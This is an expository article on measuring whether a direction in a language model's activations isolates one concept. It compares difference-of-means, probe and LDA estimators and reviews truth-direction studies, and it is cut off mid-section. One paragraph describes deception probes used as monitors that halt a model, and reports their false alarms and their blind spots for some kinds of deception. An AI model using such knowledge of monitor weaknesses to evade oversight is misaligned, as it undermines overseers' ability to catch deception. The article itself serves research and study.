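# Measuring whether a direction in a language model isolates one concept

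## Concept directions and the two questions asked of them

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to represent one property of text, such as its sentiment, tense or truth. They compute it from example texts and use it to monitor what the model represents, change what it writes, or remove the property from its internal state. The technique needs few examples and no retraining, and it scales to many concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds vectors for 1,036 concepts from pairs of opposed stories. Showing that a vector represents the concept on its label and nothing else is much harder than computing one.

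### Activations, concepts and contrastive pairs

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from these vectors and adds its output to them. An activation is the model's vector at one layer for one token. It has a fixed number of entries $d$, often more than a thousand, so it is a point in $d$-dimensional space.

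The contents of that space change with depth. Braun (2025) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that early layers tend to carry grammar and local word meaning, while later layers tend to carry more abstract content. A direction found at layer 10 therefore can't be assumed to work at other layers without further tests.

The restaurant reviews "The soup was wonderful" and "The soup was awful" form a contrastive pair because they differ in sentiment and little else. A researcher runs both through the model, records the last token's activation at some layer, and subtracts the negative review's activation from the positive one's. The result reflects the change in sentiment, but also incidental differences between "wonderful" and "awful", such as how common each word is. Averaging over hundreds of pairs about soup, hotels and films cancels many of these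 incidental differences and gives the difference of means, which is the mean activation of the positive texts minus the mean of the negative ones. Another common method trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and keeps its weight vector, called the probe direction, which may differ from the direction given by the difference of means.

Definitions of a concept vary. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, include any feature that humans can understand, such as behaviours, tasks and personality traits. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use a stricter definition, in which a concept is a factor of variation that can change in isolation. They call two concepts causally separable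 if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English versus French is causally separable from male versus female, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but it is not causally separable from English versus Russian. The stricter definition matters here because it is unfair to expect a direction for one concept to have no effect on another when the two rarely vary separately in text. Braun gives the example of toxicity, which usually comes with negative sentiment.

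### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back to word vectors in 2013. Researchers noticed that the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" was close to "woman" minus "man", so adding roughly the same vector turned a male word into its female counterpart. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to the activations of language models. Its weak form is that some concepts correspond approximately to directions, and its strong form is that all or nearly all do. Braun judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, based partly on evidence from small recurrent networks in which different distances along the same axis represent different classes.

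Some theory supports the weak form. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to argue that next-token prediction and the tendencies of gradient descent (the standard training procedure) together favour linear representations. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a more sceptical account, in which the linear structure follows the model's answers. On this account, probes and steering appear to act on a concept when the statistics of the answers happen to match the researcher's labels.

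Suppose $v$ is a concept direction of length 1 and $a$ is an activation. There are three things to do with $v$:

- Reading takes the dot product $v \cdot a$, a single number that should rise as the text becomes more positive.
- Adding replaces $a$ with $a + \alpha v$ while the model runs, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A vector in this role is a steering vector.
- Erasing replaces $a$ with $a - (v \cdot a)\,v$, after which every text has a reading of zero along $v$.

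Erasing a concept means projecting it out of the activation, which also works for concepts that need more than one direction. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) write $P$ for the projection onto the subspace that holds the concept and $I - P$ for the projection that removes it. For a single direction $v$, the simplest choice is $P = vv^\top$. A zero component along $v$ does not guarantee that the concept is gone, because the activation may contain a second copy elsewhere.

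Park and colleagues noticed that people use "linear representation" for at least three claims. The first is that the differences between "woman" and "man", "queen" and "king" and all similar pairs lie along one line. The second is that a linear probe can measure the probability of a concept value. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts. They proved that the claims are linked in an idealised setting, given a special rule for computing angles (the causal inner product). In practice, researchers often have evidence for only one claim, usually the second. Even if a probe sorts positive from negative reviews with 99% accuracy, positive reviews may not all differ from negative ones in the same direction, and the probe may measure more than sentiment. In Park and colleagues' example, if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French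 could also pick up maleness.

### Consistency and disentanglement

That leaves two properties to measure. Linear consistency is the extent to which a concept has the same direction across examples, samples or contexts. Linear disentanglement is the extent to which reading or changing the concept along its direction leaves other concepts unaffected. Braun lists two similar properties, each of which a direction may or may not have. He calls a direction universal if it is the same in every context and language, though the distance along it may vary. For example, "actor" and "actress" may be closer together than "man" and "woman". He uses "disentanglement" to mean that the directions of different concepts are at right angles to each other.

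A made-up activation space with three coordinates shows that neither property implies the other. The table gives the change in an activation when one concept in the text switches, either from negative to positive sentiment or from casual to formal wording.

| | Sentiment, restaurant reviews | Sentiment, film reviews | Formality, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
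| Model B | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |

In model A, the sentiment step is the same everywhere, so consistency is perfect, but a reading along that step mixes sentiment with formality. If a casual complaint sits at the origin and scores 0, a formal complaint scores 1, a casual rave scores 2 and a formal rave scores 3. In model B, formality has no effect on a reading along the direction derived from the restaurant reviews, (1, 0, 0), as desired, but the sentiment of a film review has no effect on it either.

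In model A, reading along (1, 0, 0) would fix the problem, since that direction responds to sentiment but not to formality. But adding (1, 0, 0) to an activation as a steering vector makes the text both more positive and more casual, because the vector equals the sentiment step minus the formality step. The original sentiment step, (1, 1, 0), changes only sentiment when used for steering, even though reading along it mixes the two concepts. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) makes the same point about real models, where adding a probe's weight vector to an activation can change concepts unrelated to the probe. Whether a direction isolates a concept therefore needs to be tested separately for reading and for steering.

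Real cases are less clear-cut than the table, but something like model B occurs in image models. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) looked for the step from "two" to "three" in pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a model trained on labelled images, the individual steps for dots had an average cosine of 0.50 with their shared direction, and the steps for fingers had an average of 0.59 with theirs. The dots' direction had a cosine of only 0.04 with the steps for fingers. Language models may do better, because "three dots" and "three fingers" share a word in text that pictures lack, but they could have the same problem.

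Language-model researchers have argued about truth directions more than directions for any other concept. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes only on simple statements, and they still worked on logical combinations of statements and on short question answering. This is good evidence of consistency. But the paper acknowledges that the probes likely capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, and a direction for "most people would agree" could pass the same tests.

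*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions can be inconsistent. From layer 4 onwards, probes separated plain true statements from plain false ones almost perfectly. On negated versions of those statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 rated true statements as false and false ones as true. One possible explanation is that the early direction tracks whether the things in the sentence go together, as Paris and France do, and is unaffected by the "not". In that case, the direction would be a fairly consistent measure of association rather than an inconsistent measure of truth. The two properties are logically separate, but a failure of one is often the first sign of a problem with the other.

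Steering can also fail to isolate one concept. Braun cites an experiment in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests, and *SteeringControl* (2025) cites earlier work in which steering refusal made answers less factual. Some of this interference may be unavoidable, because a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the smallest case, in which three independent concepts are represented in two dimensions and changing one must disturb others.

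This matters most to someone who uses a concept direction as an alarm, such as a company that monitors a "deception" direction while its model works and halts the model when the reading rises. *Position* (2026), a paper on the standard of evidence in misalignment research, tested existing deception probes on honest material that merely looks deceptive, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, a medieval peasant character with medieval beliefs, and a translator rendering someone else's lie. The probes often raised false alarms. Other probes, in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), detected that the model was working under a deceptive prompt but not whether it then deceived successfully. Such probes may still be useful, but not as alarms for successful deception. There may also be no single deception direction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain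 and colleagues (2026) measured probes by AUC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores above a random honest one. Their best universal probe gained 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception with hindsight gained 0.108. The hindsight inflates the second figure, but a company with one alarm should still expect it to miss some kinds of deception and to go off on some honest material.

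### What "disentangled" means

The word "disentangled" is older than the work on language models, and for years researchers used it without an agreed definition. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposed one based on changes in the world. Its example is a grid with a single object that can move up, down, left or right, reappearing at the opposite side when it leaves the grid. The object can also change colour in steps around a circle of hues. These changes form a group, a set of transformations that one can chain together and undo. The group splits into three subgroups, one each for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

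Now let $f(w)$ be the model's representation of the world state $w$. The definition requires that a change $g$ in the world have a matching change in the representation, $f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$. It also requires that the representation space split into independent subspaces,

$$Z = Z_{\text{horizontal}} \oplus Z_{\text{vertical}} \oplus Z_{\text{colour}},$$

so that each subgroup acts on its own subspace and leaves the rest untouched. A representation with these properties is disentangled with respect to that particular decomposition. If every change also acts on its subspace as a matrix, it is a linear disentangled representation.

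The definition depends on the chosen decomposition, and some decompositions that look natural do not exist. For example, the rotations of an object in space cannot be split into rotations about three axes with independent subspaces, because turning the object about one axis and then another gives a different result from doing the same in reverse order. Higgins and colleagues assume that a useful decomposition has already been found, and they define the property without offering a score for it.

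"Linear" means something different here than in "linear representation hypothesis". In the grid world, enough steps around the hue circle bring the object back to its original colour. A matrix that rotates a two-dimensional subspace can reproduce this cycle, but repeatedly adding the same steering vector can't, because the activation only moves further away. A model could therefore have a linear disentangled representation of colour in the 2018 sense without having a concept direction for it.

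Work on language models keeps the intuition but drops most of the group theory. Naowarat and colleagues explicitly reinterpret the 2018 definition through erasure. Their subspace for gender counts as disentangled from profession if a classifier cannot predict profession from the subspace ("high purity") and can still predict it almost as well from what remains after the subspace is erased ("low interference"). *Ravel* (2024) is a benchmark for the "attribute disentanglement problem", and tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity from the others. It includes 3,552 cities, each with a country, a language, a continent and other attributes.

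Neither consistency nor disentanglement has one standard formula; each name covers a family of scores. For consistency, Sonthalia and colleagues take the activation difference $\Delta_k$ of each of $n$ pairs, average the differences of all the other pairs into a direction $\hat{v}_{-k}$, and report the mean cosine

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \cos\left(\Delta_k, \hat{v}_{-k}\right).$$

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), also on image models, uses a stricter test. It sums one fixed vector per concept value and measures how much of the variation in the representations the sum reproduces, so the steps have to match in length as well as direction.

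*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) measures disentanglement with a score from 0 to 1, computed from the cosines between one concept direction and all the others. A score of 1 means the direction is orthogonal to all the others. A classifier test can disagree with this score, because when two concepts tend to occur together in the data, a classifier can predict one from the other's direction even if the directions are orthogonal. *Capsule Lens* (2026) uses its own disentanglement score and tracks it across layers.

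Some scores are named after one property but measure the other. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) calls a vector semantically pure if a second language model, acting as judge, names similar concepts in the steered answers to many instructions. This is closer to consistency, because a vector that made every answer both cheerful and vague could score very well. It is unrelated to the purity that Naowarat and colleagues measure.

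## Why probes and mean differences give different directions

Two researchers can compute a sentiment direction from the same activations and labels, one with a difference of means and the other with a probe, and get clearly different vectors without either making a mistake. The difference of means estimates how an activation changes when a text goes from negative to positive. A probe direction is the vector whose readings best separate positive texts from negative ones. These two vectors usually differ when activations also vary for other reasons, as they always do in practice. A score for consistency or disentanglement therefore depends partly on which kind of direction the researcher scored.

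### How the common estimators work

Of all unit vectors, the one along the difference of means, $\Delta\mu$, puts the average projections of the two groups of texts furthest apart. It doesn't depend on how widely each group's activations scatter around their mean. Contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, uses this vector up to a scale factor, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

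Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does take the scatter into account. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how activations vary among texts with the same label. LDA looks for the vector $w$ that maximises

$$\frac{(w \cdot \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma_W\, w},$$

the squared gap between the average readings divided by the variance of the readings within each group. The solution is $w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$. The inverse reduces the weight on directions where texts with the same label vary a lot and increases it where they vary little. This gives the same direction as the difference of means only in special cases, such as when the scatter is equal in every direction.

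Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, turns the reading into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$. With labels $y_i$ equal to 1 or 0 and an offset $c$, it minimises

$$-\sum_i \Big[\, y_i \log \sigma(w \cdot h_i + c) + (1 - y_i)\log\big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot h_i + c)\big) \Big],$$

usually with an added penalty on the length of $w$. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression and LDA agree given unlimited data. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate the training texts perfectly, and the two methods part ways. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the logistic direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest possible gap between the groups. That direction depends only on the examples closest to the boundary.

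Principal component analysis (PCA) of pair differences takes the activation difference $\Delta_k$ for each contrastive pair and finds the unit vector $w$ with the largest average value of $(w \cdot \Delta_k)^2$. This is sensible if the concept is the largest thing that changes between the two texts of a pair. The sign of $w$ is arbitrary, so the researcher has to check which end means "positive". A more serious problem is that PCA software often subtracts the average difference first by default. That average is the difference of means, so subtracting it removes the shift the researcher was looking for and leaves only the variation among the pairs' differences.

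The lengths of the pair differences also affect the mean direction. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) scale every difference to length 1 before adding them up, so that a few very long ones can't dominate the sum. They show that this gives the maximum-likelihood estimate if the scaled differences scatter around the true direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere.

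LDA has a practical problem in language models. $\Sigma_W$ has a row and a column for every dimension, and with fewer examples than dimensions it has no inverse. The standard repair adds a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ approaches the difference of means, and as $\lambda$ shrinks, the correction for scatter gets stronger. Sadeghi and Becker find that reading and steering work best at different values of $\lambda$. They also warn that the effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the model. The average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model, so $\lambda = 1$ would give close to a difference of means in LLaMA and almost the full correction for scatter in Gemma.

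### A worked example with two concepts

Suppose an activation space has two dimensions and holds two concepts. Let $a$ be sentiment, equal to $+1$ for positive texts and $-1$ for negative ones, and let $b$ be formality, equal to $+1$ for formal texts and $-1$ for casual ones. The activation is

$$h = a\,u + b\,v, \qquad u = (1, 0), \quad v = (0.6, 0.8).$$

Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. We assume for now that sentiment and formality are independent, so all four combinations are equally common.

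Positive texts have an average activation of $u$, since their formality averages out to zero, and negative texts have an average of $-u$. So the difference of means for sentiment is $\Delta\mu = 2u$, which is exactly the change in a text's activation when its sentiment switches from negative to positive and its formality stays the same.

Reading along $u$ works less well:

$$u \cdot h = a + 0.6\,b.$$

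A formal rave scores 1.6, a casual rave 0.4, a formal complaint $-0.4$ and a casual complaint $-1.6$. A classifier with its threshold at zero would get every text right, but formality can account for more than a third of a score's size.

A better reading direction needs a dot product of 1 with $u$ and 0 with $v$. The inverse covariance provides it. The covariance of $h$ is $uu^\top + vv^\top$, so

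$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This vector, $w$, gives the reading $w \cdot h = a$, which does not depend on formality. The calculation uses the covariance of all the texts together. The within-class covariance has no inverse here, because only formality varies among texts of equal sentiment, but $w_\lambda$ approaches the direction of $w$ as $\lambda$ shrinks. The maximum-margin direction is also $w$, so an unpenalised logistic probe converges to that direction too.

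Reading along $w$ is more accurate than reading along $u$ once the activations are noisy. If each coordinate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, reading along $u$ classifies about 92% of texts correctly, and reading along $w$ about 98%. Most of the errors along $u$ come from casual raves and formal complaints, whose readings are close to zero before the noise is added.

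But $w$ is a poor steering vector. To see what it does to the two concepts, write it as a combination of $u$ and $v$:

$$w = 1.5625\,u - 0.9375\,v.$$

Adding $w$ raises sentiment by 1.5625 and lowers formality by 0.9375, the same kind of side effect that $(1, 0, 0)$ had in model A. The component of $w$ that points away from formality makes $w$ a clean reading direction, but it also causes this side effect when $w$ is added. So $u$ is the writing direction for sentiment and $w$ is the reading direction, and their cosine is 0.8.

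Projecting out $u$ also erases sentiment better than projecting out $w$ in this example. It leaves $(0,\, 0.8b)$, which contains formality and no sentiment, whereas projecting out $w$ leaves $(0.6a + b)\,v$, from which a classifier can still partly recover sentiment. More generally, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, derive from an earlier theorem on concept erasure that if projecting out a single dimension leaves no linearly readable information about a two-valued concept, that dimension must be the difference of means.

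Small overlaps with many concepts can separate the reading and writing directions as much as one large overlap. With one other concept at cosine $c$, the two directions have a cosine of $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which is 0.8 for $c = 0.6$ and about 0.995 for $c = 0.1$. With fifty other concepts at right angles to each other, each with a cosine of 0.1 to $u$, a reading direction that cancels all of them has a cosine of only $\sqrt{1 - 50 \times 0.01} \approx 0.71$ with $u$. A probe direction and a difference of means can therefore have a low cosine even when the concept is perfectly consistent.

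### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists faced the same problem before language-model researchers. They record brain activity through many channels, such as electrodes on the scalp, and train linear classifiers to tell what a person is seeing or doing. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that the classifier's weights can be misleading about where the relevant activity happens, so a surgeon who relied on them could cut in the wrong place.

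Their simplest example has two channels. Channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal best, so the classifier's weights are $(1, -1)$, which are equally large even though channel 2 contains none of the signal. In a second example, where the noise is correlated between the channels, the best classifier puts twice as much weight on the channel without the signal. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and channel 2 has 0.04, but the weighted combination reaches 0.92.

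Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weight vector a filter, and the vector describing how strongly the signal appears in each channel a pattern. In the two-concept example, $w$ is a filter and $u$ is a pattern. For a single filter, the conversion is

$$\text{pattern} \;\propto\; \Sigma_h\, w = \mathrm{Cov}(h,\; w \cdot h),$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations. In words, measure how each coordinate varies together with the classifier's output. In the example, $\Sigma_h w = u(u \cdot w) + v(v \cdot w) = u$, so the conversion turns the reading direction back into the writing direction. Sadeghi and Becker show that the same happens with LDA in general, as converting its direction returns the difference of means exactly when the covariances are known exactly.

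Simulations suggest that filters and patterns differ a lot with realistic amounts of data. Haufe and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements in 64 channels. Each recording was 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% random noise. The filters' correlation with the true pattern ranged from 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the penalty used in training. Converting the filters to patterns raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance between each channel and the label, which is proportional to the difference of means, did just as well. Penalties that favour simpler weights improved the filters somewhat but didn't solve the problem, because a simple filter can correspond to a complicated pattern and vice versa.

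The conversion is now common in brain research. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it to recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, but uses only the sizes of the resulting weights because class labels, penalties and correlated sources can affect their signs. In language models, a pattern describes how activations vary together with a concept, but later layers may not respond to that variation. Testing whether they do requires changing the activations and looking at the output.

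### Mass-mean probing and truth directions

Marks and Tegmark did this for truth, using LLaMA-2 models and simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Their argument against logistic regression follows the example above, with truth in place of sentiment and an unrelated feature in place of formality. If the two features are independent but their directions aren't at right angles, logistic regression tilts the probe away from the truth direction to cancel the unrelated feature. This tilt improves accuracy, so higher accuracy doesn't show that a probe is closer to the truth direction.

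*The Geometry of Truth* proposes mass-mean probing, which uses the difference of means $\Delta\mu$ as the candidate truth direction. To classify texts unlike the training data, the probe projects their activations onto $\Delta\mu$. For new texts of the same kind as the training data, it projects onto $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ instead, which is the LDA direction and is equivalent to using the difference of means after whitening the activations. In both cases, $\Delta\mu$ remains the vector that represents the concept.

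The directions were tested on prompts containing a few statements about Spanish words labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by an unlabelled one. The test shifted the model's activations along the direction at the end of the unlabelled statement. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and a score of 1 means it made the model label false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. All the directions in the table come from training on statements about cities.

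| Model and direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, mass-mean | 0.58 | 0.89 |

In the 13B model, the difference of means was far better, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the two probes performed similarly.

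Part of the gap may come from the shifts having different lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moved the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by that direction's own probe. The logistic shift's length is then the mass-mean shift's length multiplied by the cosine between the two directions, so a cosine of 0.3 would make it 30% as long. The result shows that logistic directions can make weak steering vectors under a natural scaling, but not how much of that weakness would remain if the shifts were equally long.

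Nguyen and Leng cite earlier work in which steering for truthfulness with probe directions did significantly worse than steering with activation differences. In an Alignment Forum post, Fabien of SaferAI tested gender directions in the language model GPT-J by taking two sentences that differed only in "her" and "his" and replacing the component of one sentence's activations along the gender direction with the other's. If the direction held all the information about gender, the model's predictions should have followed the sentence that supplied the component. With directions from ordinary probes, they mostly didn't, even on test sentences of the same simple form as the training sentences. Probes did better in the smaller model GPT-2.

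### Correlated labels

So far sentiment and formality were independent. Now suppose that positive reviews in the sample tend to be formal, so that the two concepts agree in 75% of the texts and have a correlation of 0.5. The average formality is then $0.5$ among positive texts and $-0.5$ among negative ones, and the difference of means becomes

$$\Delta\mu = 2u + v = (2.6,\; 0.8).$$

Adding this vector to a negative text's activation makes the text positive but also moves it halfway from casual to formal, even though the vector's cosine with $u$ is still 0.96. Using the vector to read sentiment mixes the two concepts even more. Since $\Delta\mu \cdot h = 2.6a + 2.2b$, the direction labelled "sentiment" is almost as sensitive to formality as to sentiment. Most researchers would take a cosine of 0.96 as a sign that the direction is nearly right, so they would miss this problem if they checked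 only the cosine.

The table compares the difference of means with LDA, with and without the correlation. As before, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 in each coordinate. Readings are scaled so that sentiment has a weight of 1.

| Estimator | Correlation of $a$ and $b$ | Reading | Change in $b$ when adding raises $a$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0 | $a + 0.60b$ | 0 |
| Difference of means | 0.5 | $a + 0.85b$ | $+0.50$ |
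| LDA, no noise | 0 or 0.5 | $a$ | $-0.60$ |
| LDA, with noise | 0 | $a + 0.12b$ | $-0.52$ |
| LDA, with noise | 0.5 | $a + 0.26b$ | $-0.41$ |

Without noise, LDA finds the same reading direction however strongly formality and sentiment are correlated, because the texts that break the pattern, such as casual positive ones, are enough to tell the two concepts apart. With noise, a text's sentiment can be hard to read while its formality is clear, so guessing that formal texts are positive improves accuracy on this sample. The reading's dependence on formality more than doubles, and the probe will do worse on new texts without the correlation.

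Converting a filter into a pattern doesn't remove the contamination. With a correlation of 0.5, the conversion turns $w$ into $u + 0.5v$, which is the contaminated difference of means again. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that when two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one also highlights channels that belong to the other, and that no analysis of the recordings can show whether the link comes from the brain or from the design of the experiment.

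Truth is hard to isolate because true statements are usually also probable ones. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was 0.85 for the statements about cities and 0.95 for the Spanish translations. So they also trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a very likely word or an unlikely one. These probes did worse than chance at classifying statements in datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, which is good evidence that the models represent truth as more than the plausibility of text.

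However, the mass-mean direction from this non-factual text worked surprisingly well for steering. In the 13B model, it scored 0.70 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.54 for the reverse. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the 0.95 correlation between probability and truth in the Spanish test statements may explain this. A steering test doesn't protect against a correlation that is also present in the test texts, because making a statement there look more probable has nearly the same effect as making it look true.

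### What balancing and matched pairs can repair

The most direct fix is to balance the data. With equal numbers of all four combinations of sentiment and formality, the $v$ term disappears and the difference of means is $2u$ again. If all four combinations are present but in unequal numbers, a researcher can compute the difference of means separately for formal and casual texts and average the two, which also gives $2u$. Marks and Tegmark balanced their city statements in a similar way. They sampled the wrong countries for false statements at the same frequencies as the correct countries in true ones, so that statements ending in "China" weren't more likely to be true than others.

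Another option is to add data with the opposite correlation, such as negated statements. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". In the negated city statements, the correlation between truth and log probability was $-0.63$. In the two-concept example, a second sample with a correlation of $-0.5$ has a difference of means of $2u - v$. Pooling it with an equally large sample whose difference is $2u + v$ gives $2u$. In the 13B model, adding negated statements raised the mass-mean steering scores from 0.77 to 0.85 and from 0.90 to 0.97.

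Marks and Tegmark tried a similar step with number comparisons, adding statements of the form "$x$ is smaller than $y$" to those of the form "$x$ is larger than $y$". This improved classification of the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model the mass-mean steering scores fell from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. Cancelling one known correlation evidently doesn't guarantee a better direction for steering, and Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for the drop.

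Balancing only works for concepts that someone has labelled. Contrastive pairs also remove unlabelled properties that the two texts share, because these cancel out in the difference. If each pair in the example switches sentiment and keeps formality fixed, every difference equals $\pm 2u$, and both the average difference and PCA recover $u$. If the texts are matched randomly, so that formality also varies within pairs, the average difference is still $2u$, but the PCA direction tilts towards formality. If the software subtracts the average difference first, PCA returns $v$, the formality direction, without an error message. Scaling each difference to length 1 before averaging gives less weight to differences that add formality, because they are longer than those that remove it when $u$ and $v$ partly point the same way, as they do here. Adding the resulting vector lowers formality by 0.15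 for every unit of sentiment.

Pairs can't remove anything that changes every time the concept does. Nguyen and Leng give the example of "king" and "queen", which differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. If "man" and "woman" are added, card rank no longer changes in every pair, but other features are harder to separate from the concept. Changing "France" to "Italy" in a statement about Paris changes its truth, its probability and the association between the city and the country. For some concepts, the link is logical. To build statements joined by "and", Marks and Tegmark made each half true independently with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, so that the whole was true half the time. The first half is still true in all of the true statements and in only 41% of the false ones. No choice of probabilities could remove that link, because an "and" statement is true only when both halves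 are true.

In the extreme case, where $b$ always equals $a$ in the sample, the activation is $h = a(u + v)$ and the data contain no information about which part belongs to which concept. Every estimator then returns some mixture of the two, and collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't separate them.

Even perfect pairs don't remove the overlap between $u$ and $v$. Their mean difference is the correct writing direction, $u$, but a reading along it is still $a + 0.6b$. If a researcher uses this mean difference as a monitor, it will respond to formality as well, even though the direction is well estimated.

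### Probes trained on different samples

The estimators also differ in how much their directions change from one sample to the next. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) trained ten logistic probes to detect toxic responses by the language model Gemma-3-1B to toxic comments. The probes used the same layer and training procedure, but each had its own set of 500 examples from a single dataset. The cosine between two probes averaged 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33.

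In a space with more than a thousand dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The probes' average cosine of 0.25 therefore indicates that they had something in common, but most of each vector was specific to its sample. If each probe is a shared direction plus independent errors of equal size, each has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ with the shared direction, and the average of all ten would have a cosine of about 0.88 with it. Probes can detect a concept well despite low agreement. After ordinary fine-tuning of the model, two other probes from separate samples still detected toxic responses with an AUC of 0.957.

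Wehner and Fritz suggest three causes: the samples differ, many nearly unrelated directions classify equally well in a high-dimensional space, and training ends in different local minima. The last can't be right for the probes they describe, because logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has exactly one minimum. Two runs on the same data must therefore reach the same direction if both run to completion. When such probes differ between random seeds, either the seed also determined which examples were used for training or the training stopped too early.

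Other methods give different results on identical data. Fabien got better gender directions from RLACE, a method that searches for a direction whose removal prevents linear classifiers from separating the two groups. But RLACE's results varied between runs, and each run took hours, so Fabien had little chance to find out how large the differences were.

The difference of means should vary less between samples than the LDA direction. Its error comes from estimating two averages and shrinks as examples are added. LDA multiplies that error by an inverse covariance, which is also an estimate. In a direction where the within-class variance is 0.01, the inverse multiplies any chance gap between the groups by 100. Haufe and colleagues saw this effect in brain recordings. Filters from the same person in the same session often differed considerably, while the corresponding patterns stayed relatively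 stable. They conclude that it makes more sense to average patterns than filters. For the toxicity probes, comparing the differences of means from the same ten samples would help show whether toxicity lacks a stable direction in the model or whether 500 examples are too few to estimate a probe's direction reliably.

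## Linear consistency within one dataset

The toxicity probes had an average cosine of 0.25, which could mean either that the model lacks a stable toxicity direction or that the samples were too small. Agreement between two estimated directions depends on how similar the individual examples are and how many went into each estimate. So a researcher needs separate scores for the agreement between single contrastive pairs and the reliability of their average, which are easy to confuse because both are cosines.

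### Scores computed from pair differences

Take $n$ contrastive pairs and scale each activation difference to length 1, so that $u_k = \Delta_k / \|\Delta_k\|$. The mean pairwise cosine is

$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot u_j.$$

This is the expected similarity between the changes in two randomly chosen pairs. Its expected value doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

Many papers instead compare each difference with the average of all of them, $\bar{u}$. For vectors of length 1, this score follows directly from the pairwise cosine:

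$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \cos(u_k, \bar{u}) = \|\bar{u}\| = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,\bar{c}}{n}}.$$

The trouble is that every difference is itself part of the average, which inflates the score. The leave-one-out cosine, which Sonthalia and colleagues use for images, avoids this by comparing each difference with the average of the others:

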